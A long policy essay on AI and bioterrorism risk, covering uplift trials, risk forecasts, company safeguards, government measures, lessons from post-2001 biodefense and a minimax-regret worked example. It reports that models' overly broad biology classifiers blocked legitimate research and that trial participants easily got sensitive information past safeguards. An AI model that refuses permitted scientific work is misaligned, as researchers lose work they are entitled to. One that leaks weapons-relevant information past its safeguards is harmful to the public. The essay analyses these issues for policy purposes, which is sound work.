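Righetti ties this scenario to two results that researchers could observe. A controlled trial would have to find that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". If both happened and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional harm at about $100 billion a year, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's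 safety framework. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000.

The estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the two ranges overlap. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures are close to those from the July 2025 survey but do not independently confirm them, because Righetti drew on a forecasting survey and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run one for the project.

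The model's weakest input is the share of people who would attempt an attack. This tiny fraction is based on very few historical cases, and the assumption that AI would double it also doubles the result. The model's main advantage is that a critic can change the share and see how the result changes.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar method to look for a common limit that could apply to every AI company. They multiplied the expected number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each. They produced a provisional figure for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support one. Righetti's exercise is still useful, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten may be enough to show that a danger deserves attention. But a company cannot use such an estimate to determine exactly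 which model is too dangerous to release.

### What novices achieved with AI

The most direct evidence comes from trials of uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases a person's ability to cause biological harm. Researchers measure it with safer tasks that require similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

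The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory work.

| | With AI | Internet only |
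|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance, though the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps within the tasks, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Combining all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

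So the mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval for the core tasks is 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, or about 17%. That would be a gain of more than ten percentage points, roughly the size of Righetti's threshold, although that threshold is for a different task, making influenza.

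The result surprised the 77 forecasters, whose median prediction had been 27% success with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 16% and 8%, although the groups were too small for a firm ranking. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI on the virology test, which it passed years earlier than they expected, and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory.

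AI helped so little partly because it gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what SecureBio and RAND found when they reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task began with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

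The success rate for the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. It could also have been lower, because people who chose the wrong pieces might have been worse at laboratory work too. 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find more uplift.

AI already helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This does not mean that the novices had become experts, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. The AI models often scored higher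 alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that people with more practice could get more out of the models.

Nearly 90% of the participants also said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This is a reason for concern about the safeguards of mid-2025, though a workable weapon requires much more than dual-use information.

### Why some specialists are less worried

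Early sceptics argued that chatbots offered nothing new. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with internet access, and that information was only one of many things an attacker would need. The first conclusion is out of date because models are now much better. Findings in this field often go out of date this way. At a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one participant noted that research shaping policy that year had appeared in 2024 and tested models from 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

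Arguments about motive have held up better. Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, and they said that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and it may kill the attacker's own supporters. AI also makes bombings and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it does not obviously make biological weapons more attractive by comparison. These arguments are convincing for groups with political aims, but less reassuring about someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, whoever they are.

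Olvera asked two of these practitioners how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard the last steps are and whether colleagues would notice someone working in the laboratory at night. Righetti's central estimate, which includes people outside universities, is about 89,000.

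The United States trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Skill alone evidently does not lead people to attack. Most specialists who spoke to Transformer in early 2026 worried more about skilled people using AI than about novices using it. Tests by AI companies supported this view, as models tended to speed up experts' research but could confuse beginners.

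In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported five worrying biology cases from real use. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. These cases are a reason not to judge the risk only by trials with novices. They cannot show who is most dangerous, because there are only five and scientists are the people most likely to ask a chatbot advanced biology questions.

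Scientists at SecureBio think the sceptics rely too much on beginners' lack of skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' trial provides evidence for both sides. More than nine-tenths of the novices failed, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. But five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so some novices can overcome their inexperience without its help.

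### What AI companies have done

Companies' own assessments became more alarming during 2026. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a guide to the company's safety documentation. Anthropic still called the risk of catastrophe "very low but not negligible". OpenAI has been extending its tests beyond what novices can do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another in which it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms.

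Anthropic's main precaution has been to offer the same model with two levels of protection. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each request. When a classifier detects a forbidden subject, a less capable model answers instead. At first, Anthropic set the biology classifier so broadly that it blocked almost every biology question.

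AI researchers immediately criticised the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes people who never ask about biology, so the figure for biologists must have been far higher.

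Two months later the company narrowed the classifier, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Patients could now ask about their laboratory results, and students about most of their coursework. Fable still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecule design, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

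Anthropic defended the initial block by arguing that perfecting the safeguards first would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months. That argument is fair for programmers and most other users, but biologists gained little from the early release until they could use the model for their work.

Because so few users intend harm, it is hard to stop them without also stopping many legitimate users. If one biology user in 100,000 is malicious, a classifier that stops 99% of malicious users and 1% of the others will stop about 1,000 legitimate users for every malicious one. The two groups are also hard to tell apart in practice, because someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the same organism that an attacker might want.

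Professionals can instead seek an exemption by proving who they are. By September, Anthropic was offering Mythos to life scientists only through its trusted-access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). With version 5.2 in November, organisations doing beneficial biomedical research could apply through an expanded verification programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Researchers who work alone or in small laboratories may find it harder to apply than drug companies. Anthropic's August announcement gives the number of rerouted requests, but it does not estimate how much research the safeguards delayed or how long scientists waited for an exemption.

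Outsiders also have little basis for judging whether such strict limits are necessary. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although the company had given outside reviewers a version of the model to test for other dangers. An independent assessment could justify the restrictions to frustrated biologists or show that some were unnecessary.

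One company's safeguards also don't apply to other companies' models. Anterola and colleagues note that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can copy the model and remove its protections. Most specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules are already open in this way, according to Transformer. Keeping a tool private may not stop others from rebuilding it. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from published papers. It expects the agents to get better at this, which could undermine restrictions on access (AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026)).

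### What governments have done

The strongest action by the US government in 2026 was not mainly about biology. A June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users got them back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). ERP Today reports that the ban arose from cybersecurity concerns, and that Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations after the ban ended. The visible effects were that all users went without the models for several weeks, and scientists abroad went without Mythos 5 for longer.

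The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also increasingly require developers to have safety frameworks like those many had adopted voluntarily, according to Anterola and colleagues. California and New York require developers to reduce catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These laws largely let each company decide which test result would show that a model had become that dangerous. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests models for chemical and biological risks and shares its findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

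The US government has made less progress on synthesis screening, in which sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check who their customers are and what they order. Many biosecurity specialists favour these checks because an attacker with instructions from an AI model still needs physical material. In October 2023, President Biden ordered that federally funded researchers buy only from sellers who screen their orders, and officials planned to enforce this from spring 2025. President Trump cancelled Biden's order and issued one that would have extended the requirement to privately funded research, but the government missed the deadline for writing the new rules.

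In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make DNA screening compulsory. Transformer reported that no one was legally required to screen at the time. Gounder was still describing gaps in screening that September. The delay spared sellers and their customers the cost of new checks, but it also left sellers that screened competing with any that didn't.

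The most hopeful figure in the July 2025 survey, the fall in risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, is an estimate for policies that governments have not yet adopted. The estimate depends on governments requiring the most advanced models to stay proprietary, companies protecting those models against attempts to get around their safeguards, and major economies making DNA sellers screen both orders and customers. Anthropic's classifiers provide some of the assumed protection for models, but developers can still publish the weights of powerful models, and the United States had no screening requirement in early 2026.

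## Which lessons of the early 2000s carry over to AI, and which do not?

The years after 2001 are a better guide to how policy on biological threats goes wrong than to whether AI will make an attack more likely. The White House has not published its rules for testing leading AI models, which clearly repeats a fault of that period. Other faults have only partial counterparts in AI policy, and one has reversed, because companies can drop AI safeguards far more easily than officials could close BioWatch. Some mistakes would be easier to correct now than in 2003, but others could not be corrected at all.

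### The argument from precedent

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. After 2001, warnings of biological attack led the US government to adopt costly measures.
2. The mass-casualty attack did not come.
3. Today's warnings about AI resemble the earlier ones.
4. So measures based on today's warnings will probably be wasteful too.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, from DNA synthesis to gene editing and now AI, to let untrained people make biological weapons. She argues that these exaggerated expectations lead to costly and ineffective programmes, including several biosecurity projects that followed the 2001 attacks.

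The measures were costly, but not all of them were wasteful. The VaxGen contract and the smallpox campaign were, while BARDA and the FDA's emergency powers proved valuable against COVID-19. *Catching Bugs*, a 2023 paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats the select agent programme as a precedent for licensing the development of AI models, though it also draws some cautionary lessons from it.

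No large attack came, but 25 quiet years are compatible with a yearly risk of a few per cent. *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, by the Substack writer oliviahelens, rejects any inference from past quiet to future safety. It argues that the failures of Aum Shinrikyo and others show that the motive exists and only competence was missing, and that competence is becoming easier to acquire. This is a good objection to treating the record as proof of safety. But oliviahelens also calls a large attack "closer to an inevitability than a low probability event", much as Senator Frist did in 2005, and finds it surprising that none has happened. The continued absence of such an attack is a reason to lower that estimate.

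The resemblance between the two sets of warnings is the hardest premise to judge. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Al Mauroni thinks Leitenberg's criticism of the bioterrorism alarm applies almost unchanged. He grants that a model without safeguards could help with several laboratory steps, but not with obtaining a suitable strain or spreading it effectively. He says the warnings always leave out those two problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan had detailed protocols and samples from the institute that designed the weapon, yet took five years to produce it and needed the designers to work on site with its staff.

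That example is strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about an AI system that answers questions as problems arise. It also involved a state weapon made by the tonne, which is harder to produce than a small amount of a contagious virus.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a stake in the debate, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the people able to cause a plague have usually been highly trained, with careers to lose, while the people who wanted to kill at random lacked the skill. If AI supplies that skill, the long record of few attacks is no longer a good guide to the risk. He says "the best objection" is that disturbed people may not have the patience for such an attack, but he considers that flimsy protection.

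Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, describes the fears after 2001 as hype but doubts that fears about AI can be dismissed the same way. He points out that a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. But he also notes that terrorists are often educated. More than half of the 79 jihadists behind five major attacks had attended university, and more than half of those had studied science or technology. In a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, 15 of 27 AI models gave information on weapons of mass destruction that went beyond what was public.

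One good reason to take today's alarm more seriously than the one around 2001 is that outsiders can test some of the claims. Researchers have tested how much AI helped novices in a laboratory, and some forecasters lowered their estimates after seeing the result, whereas no trial could have shown whether Iraq had smallpox. Bergen gives a weaker reason, which is that AI industry leaders are raising the alarm rather than politicians. Industry leaders have interests too, and scientists as well as politicians raised the earlier alarm.

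Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Measures like the VaxGen contract were wasteful mostly because of how officials designed them.

### What happened to the 2024 case for waiting

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, an April 2024 article from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, is an early argument against acting on such warnings. In 2023 experts had said chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", and some wanted to ban openly released language models. By early 2024 the research institute RAND had found that current models did not increase the risk, OpenAI had found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, and a congressional commission agreed. ITIF concluded that early regulation would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

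The alarm and the reassurance about AI and biological risk both relied on thin evidence. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the alarming 2023 study involved about a dozen students at most and had no comparison group using only the internet. The RAND and OpenAI studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included such a group but tested planning and information gathering, not laboratory work. The same contractor was involved in both of these studies.

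Later evidence has made ITIF's factual claim out of date. A model outscored most expert virologists in April 2025, and OpenAI described one of its models that December as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, as Transformer reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, says major developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Amodei says Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in relevant areas. The novice trial's best estimate was lower, though a doubling was within its range.

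ITIF was probably right about the policies proposed in 2023. A ban on open models would have imposed a large cost to stop systems that, as far as anyone can tell, offered attackers little help. But ITIF mistakenly treated RAND's finding, which covered only the "current generation" of models, as a finding about the technology as a whole.

### Pandemics and weapons

The physician Junaid Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, draws almost the opposite lesson from American biodefense. He thinks the US government confuses pandemics with bioweapons. In his view, preparing for both with the same tools made sense while weapons resembled natural diseases, but an attacker with AI could design an agent to escape surveillance and resist stockpiled drugs. The 2022 national strategy set targets of 30 days for a test, 90 for a repurposed drug and 100 for a vaccine, and Nabi objects that these targets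 assume a naturally evolved pathogen. He says spending on pandemics takes money away from monitoring DNA orders and from work on tracing attackers.

If Nabi is right, the multi-purpose measures that look best in hindsight would do the least against the new threat. But he concedes that today's biological design tools cannot create a pandemic pathogen from scratch, and his claim that the knowledge barrier has "collapsed" is hard to reconcile with the novice trial. Hospitals would also still need masks, tests and beds in an outbreak of an engineered disease. Mauroni replies that a natural pandemic is much more likely and asks how much the government should spend on the less likely threat.

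Some of what Nabi wants would cost very little. He cites a recommendation of $8 million to $10 million a year for the federal bodies that evaluate AI models, about a tenth of what BioWatch cost. He makes a good case for adding such work but a much weaker one for taking the money from pandemic preparedness.

### The old mechanisms and their counterparts

| What went wrong | Early 2000s | Nearest counterpart in AI policy | How close |
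|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rationale | Intelligence about smallpox | Unpublished federal testing rules | Close |
| Risk borne by people who were not persuaded | Health workers | Biologists and others who lose access | Partial |
| Fixed numbers | 500,000 vaccinations | Limits on computing power | Partial |
| Suppliers who gain from the threat | Emergent | AI companies and testing groups | Partial |
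| Protective work that creates hazards | High-containment laboratories | Dangerous designs made to test defences | Small so far |
| No end date | BioWatch, the threat list | Few, since safeguards lapse easily | Mostly reversed |

The evidence on secrecy is the strongest. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November the administration refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It had also reportedly told the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly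 halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

The June order that called for the framework was aimed at cybersecurity (Brennan Center, 2026), so this is only indirect evidence about biology. Secrecy is also easier to justify in biology, where the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that governments and companies withhold key evidence to prevent misuse. But preventing misuse justifies hiding details of weapons, not the rules on which models a company must submit and what happens next. The secrecy also differs from that of 2003, when officials hid the evidence for a policy whose terms were well known. Now the terms are hidden, even though much of the evidence is public.

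Restrictions on AI also burden people who doubt the threat. Amodei acknowledges that regulation makes many companies guard against dangers they do not believe in. He was writing about AI systems acting on their own, but says his views on biology are the same. Biologists lose work, which is less serious than heart inflammation, although delays to medical research could eventually lead to deaths. Unlike the nurses of 2003, the biologists had no chance to decline. Members of the public also have no say when a company releases a risky model.

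The closest AI equivalent of the vaccination target is a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order included one, with a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump cancelled the order, but Nabi wants a new limit for biological design tools. Computing power, like the number of vaccinations, is attractive as a measure because it is easy to check. But it measures effort rather than risk, and a small model trained on dangerous data may be riskier than a large one.

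Test scores come closer to measuring danger, but they can also mislead. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents an index that combines several biological tests into one score. Scores have generally risen, but some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse risky questions. A low score may therefore mean that a model lacks knowledge or that its safeguards are working, and if someone can remove the safeguards, only a lack of knowledge is reassuring.

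More fear of anthrax meant more orders for Emergent, but AI companies have conflicting interests. Warning that a model could help make a weapon also advertises the model's power, and secret rules favour firms that have seen them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the federal framework while open-source developers were largely left out. On the other hand, Amodei says that filters for biological weapons add close to 5% to the cost of running some models, and Anthropic backed state laws that exempt smaller companies. Outside groups also have interests. SecureBio builds biological tests for AI and wants the government to require independent testing of the models it buys, and Olvera thinks advocacy organisations' incentives push them towards worst cases. These interests are reasons to check the warnings, but they don't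 show that the warnings are false.

Protective research has already created some hazards. Nabi describes a study, reported by Microsoft researchers in October 2025, that used AI to produce 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and tested whether DNA sellers' software would recognise them. Some programs missed many of the designs, while updated methods caught 97%. The study exposed a weakness, but somebody now has to guard the designs. They are much less dangerous than live organisms, because they may not work and someone would still have to make the proteins, but they are also much easier to copy.

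Programmes that never end have so far been less of a problem in AI. No law requires companies to keep their filters, and Amodei worries that each will be tempted to save money by removing them. The federal rule on DNA screening lapsed before officials could enforce it. Both cases look more like what happened to public health grants. In October 2025 the Hoover Institution described American biosecurity since the anthrax letters as a cycle of "react and forget".

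### What is new

Rules for software can change much faster than buildings. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within two months, while a BSL-4 laboratory takes years to build and decades to pay for. An excessive precaution in software can therefore do little harm if someone notices it and has a reason to correct it.

Speed also makes it easier to act without thinking. In 2002 states had less than three weeks to plan their smallpox campaigns. SecureBio writes that before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department had reportedly given the company 90 minutes to bar foreigners from the model. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department based its decision on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It can still reimpose the restriction.

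The important information is also divided differently today. In 2003 the government had intelligence that hospitals lacked. Now AI companies have the test results and the records of what users ask, while governments know more about who might attack. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue in Time that the two would have to combine their information to spot some threats. Anthropic has admitted that restricted information limits its understanding of possible attackers, according to Transformer. SecureBio says that companies often decide what outside testers may examine and need not act on the findings. Publishing the government's reasoning would have helped a hospital manager in 2003, but today it would leave out what the companies know.

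The biggest difference is that the precaution in 2003, vaccinating hospital staff, could not be undone, whereas withholding an AI model's weights can be. A hospital that waited could still vaccinate later, and a developer that waits can still release the weights later, but nobody can recall them after release. The reasoning that favoured delaying vaccination therefore also favours delaying release, at least for a model that might be dangerous. Delay still deprives researchers of the model, and it achieves little if a rival releases something similar.

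AI capabilities also change within months, whereas the smallpox virus that officials feared in 2002 was the same one doctors had fought for centuries. Most of the 25 quiet years passed before anyone had a capable chatbot, so they are little evidence of what attackers who have one would do. Rapid change also makes restrictions go out of date, since a limit that suits current models may be too loose or too strict six months later.

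## How can policy on AI and biology hold up if the forecasts prove wrong?

AI-enabled attacks are too rare for anyone to learn which forecast is right by waiting. Governments can choose measures that turn out tolerably well whether the threat is small or large, and decide in advance what evidence would lead them to tighten or relax each one. DNA screening and general preparation for outbreaks do well by this standard. Strict limits on AI models are harder to justify unless the threat is much worse than most experts think, but publishing a model's weights needs special care because it can't be undone.

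### Why waiting will not settle the matter

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a summary of the 2025 expert survey, gives a yearly chance of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and 1.5% if AI gains certain abilities. Suppose someone considers the two figures equally likely and decides to wait and see. The probability of n quiet years is 0.997^n on the lower figure and 0.985^n on the higher one. The first becomes twice the second when

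n = ln 2 / (ln 0.997 − ln 0.985) ≈ 57

After 57 years without such an epidemic, the odds would be only two to one in favour of the lower figure. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take about 247 years. A single epidemic would move the odds five to one towards the higher figure, but it would also kill 100,000 people. AI will also change so much in 57 years that neither figure would still describe the same risk.

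Forecasts of more frequent events can be tested sooner. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, science graduates attempt an attack about once in 170 years without new AI abilities and about once in eight years with them, including attempts that the police stop. About six years without an attempt would double the odds that the lower rate is right rather than the higher one. This test works only if the authorities notice attempts and make them public.

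Trials are faster still. Hong and colleagues needed only eight weeks in the laboratory to show that forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help novices. But a trial measures only one step towards an attack, using the models available at the time. Experts at a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists warned that how much AI helps also depends on equipment and materials, so a trial's result may not apply where those differ. A trial also can't measure how many people want to attack. Better evidence will narrow the range of forecasts, but officials will have to act before it does.

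### Choosing without a reliable forecast

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes worked out a method for such decisions, called robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research institute RAND. Analysts using it look for a policy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, then search for futures in which that policy would fail. Normally, analysts look for the best policy for the most likely future.

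*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running the analysis backward, which means starting from a plan and asking what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. People who start from a prediction tend either to argue endlessly about it or to trust it too much.

Their example from terrorism insurance resembles biodefense. After the 11 September attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress promised in 2002 to help pay for very large losses. When the promise came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury found that renewing it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack.

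RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would cover. The promise saved taxpayers money for most plausible values of both, and assuming almost any compensation above zero would have reversed the official finding. Congress renewed the promise. This is RAND's account of its own method, and Congress may have had other reasons, but the case shows that people can sometimes settle a policy without agreeing on the chance of an attack.

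The method measures how badly a policy can fail by its regret:

regret = result of the best policy for the conditions that arise − result of the policy chosen

Around 1950, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule now called minimax regret, under which people who cannot state probabilities choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The rule has faults, some of which Savage described himself. The 2003 RAND book notes that an extreme but very unlikely case can dominate the result. When a group uses the rule, a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by everyone else, and people can manipulate the outcome by misstating what they believe. Lempert, Popper and Bankes therefore use regret to compare policies across many futures and many opinions about what matters, and leave the final choice to the people responsible for it.

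### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration, though the middle case is close to the survey's estimate. A 0.3% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths, at $6.4 million per life, gives an expected loss of about $2 billion a year. The low case assumes a loss of $100 million a year and the high case $20 billion. Each cell shows the net benefit in $ million a year, with the regret in brackets.

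| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Threat far below forecast | As forecast | Far above forecast | Largest regret | Largest regret, counting natural outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | 0% | 0 (0) | 0 (250) | 0 (4,000) | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| DNA screening | 50 | 15% | −35 (35) | 250 (0) | 2,950 (1,050) | 1,050 | 1,550 |
| General outbreak preparedness | 1,500 | 25% | −1,475 (1,475) | −1,000 (1,250) | 3,500 (500) | 1,475 | 475 |
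| Stockpile for one agent | 500 | 10% | −490 (490) | −300 (550) | 1,500 (2,500) | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Strict limits on AI models | 2,000 | 30% | −1,970 (1,970) | −1,400 (1,650) | 4,000 (0) | 1,970 | 1,970 |

If only attacks count, minimax regret favours DNA screening. Screening wastes little money if the threat is small and still prevents some harm if the threat is large. Doing nothing is the best choice if the threat is small, but has by far the largest regret if it is large.

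The last column assumes that general preparedness, such as testing laboratories and masks, also saves $1 billion a year in natural outbreaks. Preparedness then has the smallest maximum regret, as it does whenever those savings exceed $425 million a year, less than a third of its cost. Savings on that scale are plausible, since multi-purpose assets helped against both mpox and COVID-19. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting called such capacity "no-regret", which is a slight overstatement because, even with these savings, preparedness in this example loses $475 million a year if the threat is very small.

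By the same numbers, if we count only attacks, strict limits on AI have a higher average benefit than screening only if the high case is at least 61% likely. People who think it is that likely have good reason to want the limits, and others can see that they disagree about this probability.

The example also shows that minimax regret can mislead, because it does not account for how likely each case is. Suppose the high case has a 5% chance and the middle case 95%. With natural outbreaks counted, screening has an average net benefit of $385 million and preparedness $225 million, but the rule still favors preparedness. Officials who can estimate the probabilities even roughly should use that estimate.

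Governments can also combine measures. If screening and preparedness work independently, together they would prevent 36% of the harm for $1,550 million. The strict limits would prevent less and cost $2,000 million. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result, so analysts should try many sets of numbers before relying on any ranking.

### Comparing the real options

| Option | Main cost | Value if no attack comes | How easily it can be reversed | New risk | Likely objectors |
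|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Staff to review flagged orders | Small | Easily | Leaks of customers' orders | Small sellers, customers in a hurry |
| AI safeguards with tiered access | Lost work for biologists | Small | Within months | Companies decide who may do research | Biologists, especially in small laboratories |
| Disease surveillance | Permanent laboratories and staff | High | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | False alarms, loss of privacy | Budget officials, privacy groups |
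| Cleaner air and protective equipment | Building work, replacing old masks | High | Spending can stop at any time | False confidence if upkeep is poor | Building owners |
| Agent-specific stockpiles | Restocking for decades | Low, unless a related disease appears | Hard, because manufacturers may close | Dependence on one supplier | Researchers on natural diseases |
| Limits on open model weights | Lost research and competition | Uncertain | Limits can end, but published weights stay public | Power for a few companies | Open-source developers |
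| Pre-release licensing | Delay for all users | Some, if it catches other dangers | Fairly hard once an agency exists | Secret or political decisions | Small developers |

**Synthesis screening** has advanced further than the others in recent months. On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued a policy to replace the 2024 rules. It takes full effect in October 2027, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check who their customers are, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy does not cover private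 laboratories that take no federal money.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost of screening DNA orders "modest", and some of the software is free. Skilled people still have to check the orders that the software flags, and the cost of their work becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper.

The benefit of screening DNA orders is also limited, because an attacker may have other ways to get material, which Anterola and colleagues include in their risk model. As an illustration, if an attacker has a 10% chance of success by ordering DNA and an independent 10% chance by another route, the overall chance is 19%. Perfect screening would cut it to 10%. Screening is still worth having because it is cheap.

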